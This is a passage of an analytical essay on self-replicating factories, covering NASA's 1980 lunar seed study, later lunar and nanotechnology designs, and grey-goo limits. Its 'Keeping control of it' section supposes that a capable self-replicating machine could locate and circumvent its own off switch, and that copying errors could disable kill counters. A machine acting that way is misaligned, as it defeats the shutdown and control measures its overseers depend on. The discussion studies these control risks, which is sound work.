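The most thorough calculation in the study concerns closure of materials, measured by mass. For each element *n*, the team defined an extraction ratio, the number of kilograms of soil the factory must process to obtain the amount of *n* in one kilogram of finished machinery:

Rₙ = Oₙ ÷ (Eₙ × Iₙ)

Oₙ is the element's share of the machinery, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction the chemical plant recovers. The team took Iₙ from published measurements of soil from the maria, the Moon's dark plains. It set Eₙ at 0.93 for every element.

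Copper shows how the formula works. Suppose that copper makes up 1% of the factory's mass. The soil contains 14.4 parts per million, so

R = 0.01 ÷ (0.93 × 0.0000144) ≈ 747

With copper wire, the factory would need 747 kg of soil for each kilogram of machinery, or about 75,000 tons for a 100-ton copy. The team's design uses aluminium wire instead, which avoids nearly all of this digging. Aluminium makes up 6.8% of the soil, so supplying enough for 1% of the machinery's mass takes only 0.16 kg of soil per kilogram of machinery.

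If the plant extracts all the elements one after another from the same soil, the element that is scarcest relative to need determines how much soil it must process. The team used R for the number of kilograms of soil processed per kilogram of machinery. When R is too low for some element, the plant recovers only part of what it needs, and total closure is the sum of the amounts recovered. In this example, a factory with an R of 45 would obtain 45/747, or 6%, of the copper it needs. A 100-ton copy needs 1,000 kg of copper, so 940 kg would have to come from Earth. Closure would still be 99% by mass if every other element were available.

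To apply the formula to the whole factory, the team needed to know what the factory consists of. It had no complete parts list, so it tried three different compositions:

| Assumed composition | Number of elements | Soil needed per kg of machinery for 100% closure |
|---|---|---|
| Materials the United States consumed in 1972–1976 | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| "Demandite", an average of non-fuel minerals the country used in 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
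| A direct estimate for the lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |

In all three cases closure passes 90% at a ratio between 2 and 14, and the last few per cent require ten to a thousand times as much soil. For comparison, the team calculated that making a human body would take 107,527 kg of lunar soil per kilogram. They concluded that it may be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95% and import the rest, and that a factory that has to be independent should use a small number of common elements. With the 18-element composition, full closure means processing 4,500 tons of soil a year, a plausible amount for a fleet of mining robots.

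This part of the study is fairly sound, because the soil's composition has been measured and the arithmetic is simple. Its weak point is the recovery rate, since a plant that extracts 93% of the iron from soil that is 13% iron won't necessarily extract 93% of an element present at a few parts per million. The first two compositions are also only rough guides, because a country's consumption of materials includes its cars and buildings. The formula counts only what ends up in the machinery, so any acid or other process chemicals the plant loses would add to the demand.

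The main limitation of this calculation is that a factory can have all the right elements and still be unable to make the parts. Microchips do very well in it because they are mostly silicon, which makes up 20% of lunar soil, yet they were among the first things the team expected to send from Earth.

### Whether the factory can make every part

For parts, the team relied mainly on a general argument by von Tiesenhausen and his colleague Wesley Darbro. All the machines in the world contain a finite number of parts, many of them identical. Making them takes a finite number of operations, and the number of machines needed is smaller still because some machines can make more than one kind of part. So some finite set of machines can make all the parts of all machines, including its own.

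The argument is sound but establishes very little. It starts with a set that includes all the world's industry, which nobody doubted could make its own equipment, at least with people running it. The lunar factory depends on whether a 100-ton set can do the same. To answer that, the team needed to estimate how many new parts are required in the equipment that makes each part. This number determines whether a design stays finite, but the team gave no figure for it.

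In a note to the report, W. E. Bradley described a company he had visited in Muncy, Pennsylvania. It had a machine shop, a foundry, a woodworking shop and a toolroom, and seemed able to duplicate nearly all of its own equipment with human help. His test was to list every part of every machine in the shop and check whether the shop could make it. He thought mobile robots might replace the workers and that the shop could make most of the robots' parts, but not their computer chips.

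The team turned this kind of test into a procedure. It asks whether the factory can carry out each of eleven functions for everything it consists of:

- assemble the machines and their subassemblies;
- make the parts, extract the materials and mine the minerals;
- transport, inspect and store all of these;
- repair, control and power every subsystem.

For each question, the designers ask whether the factory can do the task at all, do enough of it, and do it fast enough. If any answer is no, they add a machine, redesign one or allow more time for replication, then start again. Once all the answers are yes, they go through the list a second time to remove equipment the factory doesn't need.

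For example, the fabrication sector can cast steel and cut it with a laser, but suppose it can't make the balls for a ball bearing round enough. The designers then add a grinding machine. That machine has a motor, a grinding wheel and bearings of its own, so each of these goes through the list too. If the grinder can make bearings for itself and for everything else, but takes 14 months to make a full set, the factory fails the third version of the question and needs a second grinder or a longer replication time.

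The team called its procedure workable in theory but cumbersome. It is a method for finding a design with full closure, but it doesn't guarantee that such a design exists at any particular mass. In practice, the team expected to fall short of full closure. Its candidates for vitamin parts were microelectronics, ball bearings, precision instruments and other light items that are hard to make. If these made up 5 to 10% of each copy's mass, one seed would need only 5 to 10 tons from Earth. But doubling from 512 units to 1,024 would require 2,560 to 5,120 tons in a single working year, and the next doubling would require twice as much the year after.

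### Chips and repair

The team's plan for electronics is inconsistent. The seed is supposed to make all its own components, yet electronics come first among the items to import. The description of the fabrication sector covers casting and laser cutting but leaves out electronics, which Zachary treated in a separate feasibility paper. The table of masses lists electronics production at 3,000 in brackets, apparently kilograms, so the fabrication sector's minimum mass of 137 kg can't include it.

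Like the central computer, every robot needs electronics. So does the canopy, because its solar cells are semiconductor devices. Each copy of the factory needs 22 tons of canopy, more than a fifth of the factory's mass. If the factory couldn't make solar cells, the canopy alone could raise the share of imports well above 10%. Measurements show that silicon is abundant on the Moon, but it is an assumption that a chip and solar-cell plant can fit into the seed and make copies of its own equipment.

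Automated repair is an even larger assumption. Four tons of mobile robots are supposed to assemble the factory and find and fix faults anywhere in it. The growth figures don't account for wear, and every unit in the table is still running at the end. If a tenth of each year's output went into replacing worn parts, the factory would multiply by 1.9 a year instead of 2, and after ten years it would be 613 times its original size instead of 1,024 times. If the average part lasted only a year, all of the output would go into replacements and the factory wouldn't grow at all. Lunar dust, large temperature swings and hydrofluoric acid all damage machinery, so the lifetime of parts matters as much as the speed of production.

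The team conceded that the automation and machine intelligence it needed were beyond the state of the art, but expected them within two or three decades. Freitas and Zachary pointed to factories already moving in this direction, including a robot-building plant that Japan's Fanuc was about to open. At the American manufacturer Ingersoll-Rand, a computer ran six machine tools that could make about 500 different parts, with three operators and a supervisor on each shift. The same work would have taken about 30 manually operated machines and 30 operators. This is good evidence that computers could direct metal cutting, but the system received its metal and tools from outside and still had four people on hand when something went wrong.

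The team also considered less automated arrangements. Workers on Earth could operate the lunar machines by remote control, people could supervise while the factory handled routine tasks, or people could live there and help it replicate. Any of these would make the factory much easier to build without changing the calculation of materials.

### The proposed demonstration

The team wanted NASA to start with a laboratory demonstration on Earth. It would begin with a store of subassemblies, such as circuit cards and sections of arm, and one robot made up of a computer and one or more mechanical arms. This robot would assemble the base, computer and motor controls of a second robot, and then its arms. It would plug in the second robot's power cord, copy its own software onto a blank diskette, insert the diskette into the new robot and press the start button. The second robot would build a third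 in the same way, and all three would then make something useful. In a longer version, each robot would build two others, for a total of seven after two generations.

The team considered how the demonstration would look to an audience. The robots' computers would not be electrically connected to each other, so people would see separate machines reproducing rather than one machine expanding. The parts would be bolted together instead of glued or welded, so the robots could take one another apart and repeat the demonstration.

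Freitas and Gilbreath estimated that the demonstration would cost $5 million to $50 million in 1980 money, over about five years. The obstacles were that existing robot arms were weak for their weight, manufacturers assembled them by hand, and final assembly was among the hardest jobs for a robot. The demonstration would have avoided the difficult parts of the lunar factory because people would have made all the subassemblies. Later stages would have used simpler inputs, and the team recognised that closure would become a major practical problem only when the robots had to build the machines that make their components.

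It made four other recommendations to NASA:

- support research on processing lunar materials, finding lunar resources and running automated factories;
- design and build a lunar factory that could start operating early in the twenty-first century;
- study how a succession of such factories could spread to orbit and to other planets;
- study the social, political, military and economic consequences.

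### Keeping control of it

The team considered how to stop a factory that keeps copying itself. A counter in its instructions could go down by one with each generation and end replication at zero, or a radio signal from Earth could cut the main power supply. Cutting the power should be easier than stopping a living organism, because the factory has one central power source, whereas each cell in an organism produces its own power. Machines weighing between 100 kg and 10 tons would be harder to control because there could be so many of them. For these, the team suggested machines that become infertile when crowded, or "predator" machines that dismantle the surplus.

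These methods work only if the factory doesn't interfere with them, and the team doubted that a very capable machine could be relied on not to. The team thought a machine would probably need all four of these abilities to find and get around its own off switch: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs, and rebuilding or rewiring its own hardware. The team didn't know whether all four would be enough.

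The lunar factory needs at least two of the four abilities anyway, because it can't repair itself without inspecting itself and rebuilding its hardware. Leaving the off switch out of the factory's description of itself wouldn't help either, because Laing had shown that a machine can work out its own structure by inspection. The team concluded that it would be nearly impossible to guarantee the behaviour of an intelligent self-replicating machine. It hoped that such machines could be taught right and wrong, but gave little detail on how to do it.

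Copying errors could cause trouble even if the factories had no intelligence. If an error in its program made one factory replicate more and do less of its other work, its descendants would inherit the change and might soon outnumber the rest. The counter and the radio signal would protect against this only as long as copying errors didn't disable them too.

### What NASA did with the study

NASA didn't carry out the plan. Frosch left when the administration changed in 1981, and the new leadership chose not to fund it. Freitas and Merkle think resistance within the agency probably encouraged that decision. Von Tiesenhausen submitted a formal proposal for further work on replicating systems and closure, but apparently nothing came of it. Charles Rosen, who had founded the robotics division at the Stanford Research Institute, tried to interest the National Science Foundation in self-replicating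 robots but also failed.

The study therefore ended for lack of support, not because anyone had tested the design and found a flaw. NASA never carried out the laboratory demonstration, which was the cheapest way to learn whether the first step was realistic. The published report attracted wide press coverage, and Freitas and Merkle credit it with inspiring a similar study in Japan, where planners in the 1990s hoped that robots would build a lunar station by 2024. In June 1983 Frosch wrote to Freitas that he still considered the subject important but knew of no one working on it seriously.

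## Other designs for factories that grow from a small start

The NASA team never settled how its lunar factory would make electronics, and the designers of other seed factories faced the same problem. One group proposed importing electronics until the factory could make them, and one engineer proposed using no microchips. SpaceX, the latest to announce factories on the Moon, plans to ship chips from Earth.

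### On the seashore, in the desert and at NASA Marshall

The mathematician Edward Moore published an early proposal for a practical self-replicating machine in *Scientific American* in 1956. His "artificial living plants" would sit on a seashore and use sunlight to build more of themselves from materials in seawater, air and soil. People would harvest some for their materials, like crops. Later versions could float on the ocean or spread across deserts.

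In 1995 Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt worked out a desert version in more detail. Robots 10 to 30 cm in size would run on electrified ceramic tracks between fields of solar cells and fixed manufacturing equipment. The colony would heat ordinary topsoil with carbon and separate out ten common elements, including iron, aluminium and silicon. Lackner and Wendt described the feedstock much more specifically than Moore did, but didn't give a complete account of the materials their colony would need. A desert colony has an advantage over a lunar one because trucks can bring whatever it can't make.

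At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, von Tiesenhausen and Darbro (1980), in *Self-replicating systems*, treated replication as a systems engineering problem. They defined the elements of a basic reference system, worked out the mathematics of several ways it could grow, and discussed closure and the production of parts. In the growth plan that the NASA summer study took up, each factory stops copying itself after three copies, which gives 40 factories after three generations. If every factory kept copying at the same rate, there would be 64, but none would be making anything else. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro also proposed a 20-year development and demonstration programme, twice as long as NASA's head, Robert Frosch, had thought necessary.

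### A lunar industry that starts crude

The physicist Philip Metzger and three colleagues at NASA's Kennedy Space Center proposed sending equipment that can't copy itself and letting it improve. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016; first published in a journal in 2013) models the process in a spreadsheet.

The first landing weighs about 7.7 tons. It consists of a power station, five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. Together they turn 20 kg of soil an hour into 4 kg of parts. The metal is poor at first, so the second generation of machines has to be 2.5 times as heavy as the first to do the same work. Metzger and colleagues compare it to the machinery of the 1700s. Each later generation makes better materials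 and imports less:

- Generation 1 comes from Earth complete.
- Generation 2 needs finished boxes of electronics. An extra step, generation 2.5, adds plastics, rubber and crude electrical components.
- Generation 3 makes its own circuit boards but imports the chips. The target is to make 90% of the electronics locally.
- Generation 4 raises this to 95% and builds lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips.
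- Generation 5 makes its own chips and reaches 99%.
- Generation 6 imports nothing.

The model therefore has six numbered generations plus the intermediate one. If the machines work at full speed, a total of 41 tons lands on the Moon, which doesn't require SpaceX-sized cargoes, and the industry ends up with as much as 40,000 tons of equipment and 100,000 robots. If they work at half speed, only 12 tons have to land, over about 20 years, but the industry reaches just 156 tons and 60 robots.

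Imports have to end for the same reason as in the NASA design. Electronics make up only about 5% of the mass of the first landing, but if that share stayed the same, doubling an industry of 40,000 tons would require 2,000 tons of electronics from Earth.

Growing from 7.7 to 40,000 tons takes about 12 doublings, or about one a year with two years between generations. That pace depends on the model's assumption that each printer produces 0.5 kg an hour, whereas commercial printers at the time managed 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At the commercial speeds, one generation might need ten years to build the next, during which machines would break down and operators on Earth would need to be paid.

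Adding printers helps only up to a point, because the next generation has to include those printers too. Even a factory made of nothing but printers can't double faster than one printer can print its own mass. Metzger and colleagues put this limit at about three months for a 300-kg printer that makes 0.1 kg an hour and runs 70% of the time. Their own figures give nearly six months:

300 ÷ (0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 4,300 hours

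They suggest printing moulds instead and casting the parts in iron or aluminium, which they expect would reach 1 kg an hour. Solar cells could run the factory 70% of the time on high ground near the poles but only 40% nearer the equator, and in the model this difference cuts growth by more than a factor of ten.

In the half-speed version, the equipment stays at around 100 tons until the industry is almost independent. Metzger and colleagues note that the 1980 study gave its seed the same mass, and they take this as agreement on the scale required. The match is weak evidence, because the 1980 team chose 100 tons as a trial value.

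Making chips is the least proven step. The third generation builds 80 tons of construction equipment so that the fourth can have dust-free laboratories. Robots then build the lithography machines inside them. The paper predicts that after a couple of decades of progress in robotics, robots will do this "as easily as human workers build them on Earth". The task is easier because the first lunar chips could be much cruder than modern ones, but the model contains no design for the chip plant. It also leaves out the cost of developing the technology and of operating the early robots from Earth.

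### Why Ellery starts with the motor

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, would avoid chips by redesigning the machine around parts that lunar industry could make early. *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (Ellery, 2016) begins with the RepRap printer, which prints its own plastic parts, and lists what it would still have to make: metal rods, joints, motors, electronics and sensors. The printer would also need an arm to assemble its parts and a vehicle to fetch raw materials.

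Most of these additions contain motors. An assembly arm is a chain of motors, and lathes, drills, pumps, rock crushers and excavators all use them. Ellery concludes that if a printer can make a complete motor system (the motor, its controller and its sensors), it can make almost any machine.

The argument is a good reason to work on the motor early, but it goes too far. A lathe also needs a rigid frame and accurate bearings, and the NASA team expected to import bearings. Assembling the motor is also a complex job, as Ellery admits.

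His general method is to reduce the number of different materials, parts and processes, since each one adds to the equipment that the factory has to copy. The main material is iron. The factory would extract it from the mineral ilmenite by heating it with hydrogen to about 900 °C:

FeTiO₃ + H₂ → Fe + TiO₂ + H₂O

Splitting the water gives the hydrogen back, with oxygen left over. Structures would be made of iron and steel, and motor cores of iron with up to 3% silicon. Strong permanent magnets need rare elements such as neodymium, which even the richest lunar soils contain only in small amounts, so Ellery chose a "universal motor", which uses wire coils in both the rotating part and the fixed part around it.

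For the wire, he proposes Kovar, an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt, so that the factory doesn't have to extract aluminium. He describes Kovar as a good conductor, but its electrical resistance is almost 30 times copper's, so coils of the same size would waste far more power as heat. *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value* (Ellery, 2017) lists pure nickel as another option. Nickel has about four times the resistance of copper and would be a much better choice than Kovar.

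Nickel and cobalt are scarce in lunar soil, as are tungsten and selenium, which the design needs for electronics and light sensors. Ellery hopes to find them in the remains of metallic asteroids buried under craters, where small irregularities in the Moon's gravity might reveal them. He says nobody can guarantee usable deposits near the surface, so the factory may have to drill. The NASA team's calculation, by contrast, used soil whose composition scientists had measured.

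The wire also needs insulation. Carbon is scarce on the Moon, so the factory would make silicone, a plastic with a backbone of silicon and oxygen. This takes hydrochloric acid, and the Moon has very little chlorine. Ellery would send salt from Earth and recycle it. He would deliberately leave the factory slightly short of full closure of materials as a safety measure, since machines without enough salt couldn't multiply out of control.

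### Vacuum tubes instead of chips

Ellery rules out modern electronics because a chip plant costs around 10 billion and uses about 30 different physical and chemical processes. He would use vacuum tubes, which came before transistors. In a tube, a heated piece of metal releases electrons into a vacuum, where other electrodes control their flow. A tube is made from only a few materials, mainly nickel, tungsten, Kovar and glass. Tubes withstand radiation better than chips and can last a long time if they stay switched on at a steady temperature. One in a BBC transmitter ran for 232,592 hours, or more than 26 years.

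The same technology would help supply power. Mirrors or lenses would concentrate sunlight on a metal surface until it released electrons, turning perhaps 10% of the energy into electricity. Heavy flywheels driven by motors would store energy for the two-week night. Motors and tubes would provide movement, control and power, which would greatly shorten the list of things the factory has to make.

Tubes are bulky, however, and Colossus, the British codebreaking computer of the 1940s, already needed about 2,400 of them. Ellery therefore wants to avoid building a general-purpose computer. The factory would print a small neural network for each task, consisting of circuits that each compute

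y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

Here the x's are signals from sensors or other circuits, the w's are fixed weights, and f turns the sum into an output, for example by switching between two values. The designs for these networks would be stored in magnetic core memory, and the printer would read a design and produce the circuit.

This might be enough to run a motor or keep a vehicle from hitting rocks, but it is much less clear whether it could run a whole factory. Core memory stores each bit in its own magnetic ring, and the NASA team estimated that its seed needed 272 billion bits. Ellery argues that neural networks do the same work with less hardware, but the network his group tested on a robot had two neurons.

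### What Ellery's group has built

The group's first motor used wires of an alloy that contracts when heated, inside 3D-printed plastic parts. The coarse printed layers caused too much friction between the parts. A second version in aluminium and steel turned, but only about once a second, because the wires had to cool between contractions. The group then switched to a conventional electric motor, which ran much faster.

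The core of such a motor is normally made of thin steel sheets with insulation between them, because in solid steel the changing magnetic field would induce currents that waste energy. Few printers can combine metal and plastic in one part, so when the group printed the steel layers with a laser, it had to join them with small struts, which gave the currents a path.

By 2017 the group had motors with printed cores made of plastic filled with iron particles, which is easier to print but carries magnetism less well than steel sheets. The group had built a flat "pancake" motor with a printed frame, and had replaced the wire coils with coils printed by photolithography, a process that uses light to form a pattern. Ellery described the next stage as combining the printed coils and cores, which would give the first fully 3D-printed motor. People still assembled the motors by hand.

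The two-neuron circuit steered a small desktop robot around obstacles. That supports the idea of controlling robots with simple analogue circuits, but the group had not yet printed any electronics. The mining, the refining and the factory as a whole were still only designs. Ellery expected a working prototype similar to the RepRap in about six years and a version for spaceflight two or three years after that.

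### The business case

Ellery makes the economic case with a one-ton seed. He assumes that it costs $20,000 to put a kilogram into low Earth orbit and a hundred times as much to land it on the Moon, so delivering the seed costs $2 billion. Spread over a thousand copies, the delivery cost is $2,000 per kilogram of machinery, and over a million copies it is $2.

This works only if the copies need almost nothing from Earth. If 5% of each copy's mass were vitamin parts, at $2 million per kilogram, every kilogram of new machinery would cost at least $100,000, however many copies there were. To get that down to $2, imports could make up no more than one millionth of the mass. The calculation also leaves out the cost of developing and supervising the machines. Launch prices have fallen, too. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), its share prospectus, cites a NASA estimate of about $2,700 per kilogram for the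 Falcon 9 rocket in 2010. Cheaper launches make the seed less expensive but reduce the advantage of making everything on the Moon.

In the 2017 paper, Ellery turns to discounting, the practice of counting future income as worth less than income today. Investors add up the yearly benefits B minus costs C, reduced at a discount rate r:

net present value = sum over years i of (Bᵢ − Cᵢ) ÷ (1 + r)ⁱ

At an annual discount rate of 10%, a dollar that arrives in ten years is worth 39 cents today, so slow projects look unattractive. An ordinary factory can't make up for this because its capacity is fixed. A factory whose capacity doubled every year would grow 1,024-fold in those ten years, far more than enough to offset the discount.

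That is true of capacity, but investors' returns come from revenue. Revenue would grow as fast as capacity only if customers bought all the extra output at the same price, and the NASA team had already warned that a large increase in products would lower prices. Ellery concedes that attracting capital will be hard, and hopes that useful inventions along the way will bring in money sooner.

Ellery also assumes a very short replication time of six months per generation. He expects about a million machines within six years of the first one starting work on the Moon. That requires each machine to build two others per generation, which triples the population every six months, a doubling time of less than four months. If each machine built only one, there would be 4,096 after six years. Ellery doesn't derive the six months from the speed of his machines. By the figures in Metzger and colleagues,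 a commercial-speed printer would take roughly that long just to print its own mass once.

### SpaceX's lunar satellite factories

On 4 August 2026, Elon Musk told investors that SpaceX would build largely robot-staffed factories on the Moon to make satellites that carry AI computers. Gerut (2026) reports in *Pure insanity* that the company would take aluminium, titanium and silicon from lunar soil and ship chips and some other materials from Earth. An electromagnetic launcher, or "mass driver", would throw the satellites into space without rockets.

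On the call, Musk spoke of making solar panels and radiators on the Moon. These make sense to produce locally because they are large and fairly simple. According to SpaceQ's *Scaling its orbital data centre*, the first model of the satellite has a 70-metre wingspan made up entirely of solar panels and radiators.

Musk said little about how the factories would work. Wall (2026), in *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*, notes that he gave no details about the robots, but presumes he is counting on Optimus, the humanoid robot made by his company Tesla. Kovac (2026), in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, quotes his promise of results "faster than you think". Neither Kovac nor Gerut gives a mass for the first factory, a number of robots or a rate of expansion.

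The plan that Gerut and Kovac report did not include self-replication. Musk had come closest in February, when he spoke of a "self-growing city on the Moon", according to Newser's *Musk Says He Plans to Build Factories on the Moon*. A city can grow because rockets keep bringing people and equipment, so the phrase doesn't commit SpaceX to machines that build more machines. Making most of a satellite from lunar materials isn't replication either, because the factory could still come entirely from Earth.

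| Design | Feedstock | Starting mass | Closure | Doubling time | Least proven step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's 1980 seed | Lunar soil, sunlight | 100 tons | 90–95% by mass expected in practice | One working year, or two calendar years | Making electronics; automated repair |
| Metzger and colleagues | Lunar soil and ice, with imported electronics at first | 7.7 tons, and 12–41 tons landed in total | Rises to 100% of materials and parts by generation 6 | About one year at full speed | Robots that build a chip plant |
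| Ellery | Lunar soil, buried asteroid metal, imported salt | 1 ton in the cost example | Nearly 100% of materials, energy and information intended | Under four months, assumed | Printing electronics; finding the rarer metals |
| SpaceX | Lunar soil, with imported chips | Not announced | Most of each satellite by mass; none announced for the factory | Not announced | Robots that build and run the factory |

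SpaceX is more cautious in its risk warnings than Musk is. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reports that SpaceX told investors its plans for space-based computing and settlements on the Moon and Mars rely on unproven technologies. US law requires such warnings, and they help protect companies from lawsuits, so they don't show that SpaceX privately doubts the plan. Jaret Matthews, a former SpaceX engineer who now runs a company that makes lunar rovers, told Gerut that robots suit this kind of work, but that abrasive dust and extreme temperatures make the Moon a very hard place to operate.

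Kovac reports that Musk also claimed lunar factories could put AI into space on a scale of "1,000 times the economy of Earth", and perhaps a million times. The parts imported from Earth limit this. Suppose they make up a tenth of each satellite's mass, and that landing a ton on the Moon is no harder than putting a ton into orbit, which is a generous assumption. For the same number of rocket launches, SpaceX could then deploy at most ten times as many satellites as if it built them entirely on Earth. To deploy a thousand times as many, it would have to cut imports, including the chips and any replacement parts for the factory, to 0.1% of each satellite's mass.

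## Molecular assemblers and the dispute over whether they can work

Designers of seed factories have trouble with chips because making them takes a large industry of its own. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a machine that would make all of its parts, including its computer, by a single process. His molecular assembler would work on the scale of nanometres. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, or the width of a few atoms side by side. The assembler would hold a reactive molecule, move it to a chosen spot on the object it was building, and press it there until a bond formed. If it could build gears, motors and computers this way, it could also build another assembler. Nobody has made such a device, and scientists disagree about whether anyone can.

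### The argument from living cells

Every cell builds with molecular machines such as the ribosome, which joins amino acids into proteins and can itself assemble in a test tube from more than 50 protein molecules. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, treated this machinery as a starting point for engineers and proposed three steps:

1. Chemists design new proteins that fold into useful shapes, and bacteria make them.
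2. The proteins assemble into machines that hold and position other molecules. Cells already contain most of the necessary kinds of part, such as the rotary motor that drives a bacterium's tail.
3. These machines build a second generation out of stiff, densely bonded materials, which can work without water and at extreme temperatures.

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a solution until some collide in the right way, so it is hard to change just one of 50 identical bonds in a large molecule. A machine could pick out that bond by its position.

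The first step looked doubtful in 1981, because chemists couldn't predict how a natural protein would fold. Drexler replied that engineers only need to find some proteins that fold predictably, not understand all of them. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10^1300 possible sequences, so even if only one in 10^700 were suitable, engineers would have 10^600 to choose from. He was right about this, and researchers now design new proteins by computer. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for doing so.

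Drexler wrote that a critic would have to deny one of the three steps, and that no known principle rules any of them out. But he supports each step by analogy with something that nature or chemists already do, and the analogy is weakest for the third. Protein machines in cells make more protein machines, but none of them builds stiff machinery that works in a vacuum.

### A copy in a thousand seconds

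In his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler estimated how fast an assembler could copy itself. Freitas and Merkle reprint the passage. An assembler arm would contain about a million atoms and a simple computer about 100 million. With several arms, a tape of instructions and a tape reader, the whole replicator would come to less than 150 million atoms, which Drexler rounded up to a billion to be safe. If one arm places a million atoms a second, a copy takes

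1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1,000 seconds

or about 17 minutes. Ten hours contain 36 such periods, so one replicator in a bottle of suitable chemicals would become 2^36, or about 69 billion. Drexler added that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10^-17 kg, so this takes 65 doublings, or 18 hours. By the same arithmetic the replicators would outweigh the Earth after 38 hours, but they would run out of chemicals long before that. The bottle is the feedstock, and it supplies both the materials and the energy in a form that the replicator can use.

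The 1,000-second figure depends on the speed of the arm. Drexler defended that speed by noting that a fast enzyme can process almost a million molecules a second. But such an enzyme repeats the same reaction on whatever molecules drift into it, while an assembler has to put different pieces in different places. The ribosome, a closer comparison, adds about 20 amino acids a second in bacteria, or some 300 atoms. At that rate, a single ribosome would need more than five weeks to place a billion atoms. Bacteria copy themselves in 20 minutes only because each has thousands of ribosomes working at once.

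Drexler's other argument for speed is that small machines have less far to move. An arm of length L moving at speed v can make roughly v/L movements a second, so an arm half as long can make twice as many at the same speed. The masses of the arm and the parts it handles both shrink with L³, so each movement still adds the same fraction of the machine's mass. The time a machine needs to process its own mass is therefore proportional to L. A factory that took a year to make its own mass would take about 32 seconds if every length in it were a million times shorter. This is why some forecasts of AI-run industry treat nanotechnology as the last and fastest stage of growth. The scaling argument is sound as mechanics, but it doesn't show that the right chemical reactions will occur at the same pace, or that the machine can get rid of its heat.

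### From assembler to desktop factory

Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes a factory instead of a single device that does everything. In Freitas and Merkle's summary of the design, small organic molecules enter in solution, and sorting devices pick them out and orient them. Machines like conveyor-fed mills join the molecules into blocks about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and robot arms then assemble these into larger blocks. After ten stages and about an hour, a factory weighing about 1 kg would have made a 1-kg product.

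The scaling argument explains why the small machines at the start can keep up with the large ones at the end. In an example from Freitas and Merkle, the last machine is a metre across and takes 100 seconds to assemble its product. A half-metre machine takes 50 seconds, so it makes two blocks in 100 seconds. Four of them make eight blocks in that time, the number needed to fill a cube twice as wide.

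The factory could copy itself in about an hour if it could make all of its own components. This is the closure problem again, and nobody has a complete parts list to check. The components that Drexler designed in detail include an arm of about four million atoms, not counting its base, power supply and controls.

Accuracy is another difficulty. Drexler calculated that thermal vibration could cause as few as one error in 10^12 operations, and wrote in 1991 that a large product might have just a few atoms out of place. Even at that error rate, his 1991 claim is too optimistic. A kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10^25 atoms, so if each one took a separate operation, there would be about 50 trillion errors. But they would be spread very thinly, and the designs in *Nanosystems* rely on spare parts and tolerate faults.

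### Runaway replicators

*Engines of Creation* also warned that tough replicators able to feed on living things could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. People soon called this scenario "grey goo". *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first attempt to calculate how fast it could happen.

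Living matter is the obvious feedstock because it supplies both carbon and energy. It is about 23% carbon by weight, while the Earth's crust is 0.03% carbon and offers very little energy. Freitas assumed a replicator of 70 million atoms that copies itself in 100 seconds. He also assumed that every new component starts working immediately, so the population multiplies by about 2.7 every 100 seconds, as in NASA's fast schedule for the lunar factory. Under these assumptions, one replicator could convert all the carbon in the biosphere in 7,600 seconds, or about two hours.

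Freitas then looked at what would slow it down:

- **Distance.** Replicators that drift on the wind at 10 metres a second need almost a month to cover the Earth from one starting point. But somebody who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut this to about 40 minutes.
- **Scarce elements.** Drexler's designs are 4 to 8% sulphur by weight, while living matter, for which Freitas uses the human body, contains 0.2%. Waiting for enough sulphur could make each copy take up to 41 times as long, though a different design might need less.
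- **Energy.** Freitas expected a replicator to use about 100 megajoules for each kilogram it builds. Burning a kilogram of wood releases 19. Turning all the biosphere's carbon into replicators would therefore take slightly more energy than burning the whole biosphere provides, and any carbon the replicators burned would no longer be available for building.
- **Heat.** All of that energy ends up as heat, and if the replicators work too fast they burn their own food.

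Heat is the firmest of these limits. The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and the amount rises with the fourth power of the temperature. If the last doubling releases an amount of heat E, and the surface must stay at or below a temperature T, the doubling takes at least

t = E ÷ (4πR²εσT⁴ − S)

Here R is the Earth's radius, ε measures how well its surface radiates, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and S is the heat arriving from the Sun. Freitas calculated that a last doubling in 1,000 seconds would heat the surface to about 2,000 K. The warming would stay within 4 °C, which he thought climate scientists would notice at once, only if the replicators took about 20 months.

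The 20-month figure is too long by Freitas's own assumptions. It corresponds to 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter on Earth, but the carbon supply allows at most 23% of that mass to become replicators, and the last doubling makes only half of them. Correcting for both gives a little over two months. The result also depends on how much energy replicators waste. Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory, though no known design comes close. At that level, even Freitas's uncorrected figures allow the last doubling to happen in about 1,000 seconds without boiling water.

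The calculation makes a surprise takeover within hours look very unlikely, but doesn't rule out a slower one. Freitas's reassurance also depends on people watching for the heat and having defences ready, and he expected those defences to use equally advanced nanotechnology. He thought such replicators were very unlikely to arise by accident, because designing a machine that can digest every kind of living thing would take long, deliberate effort.

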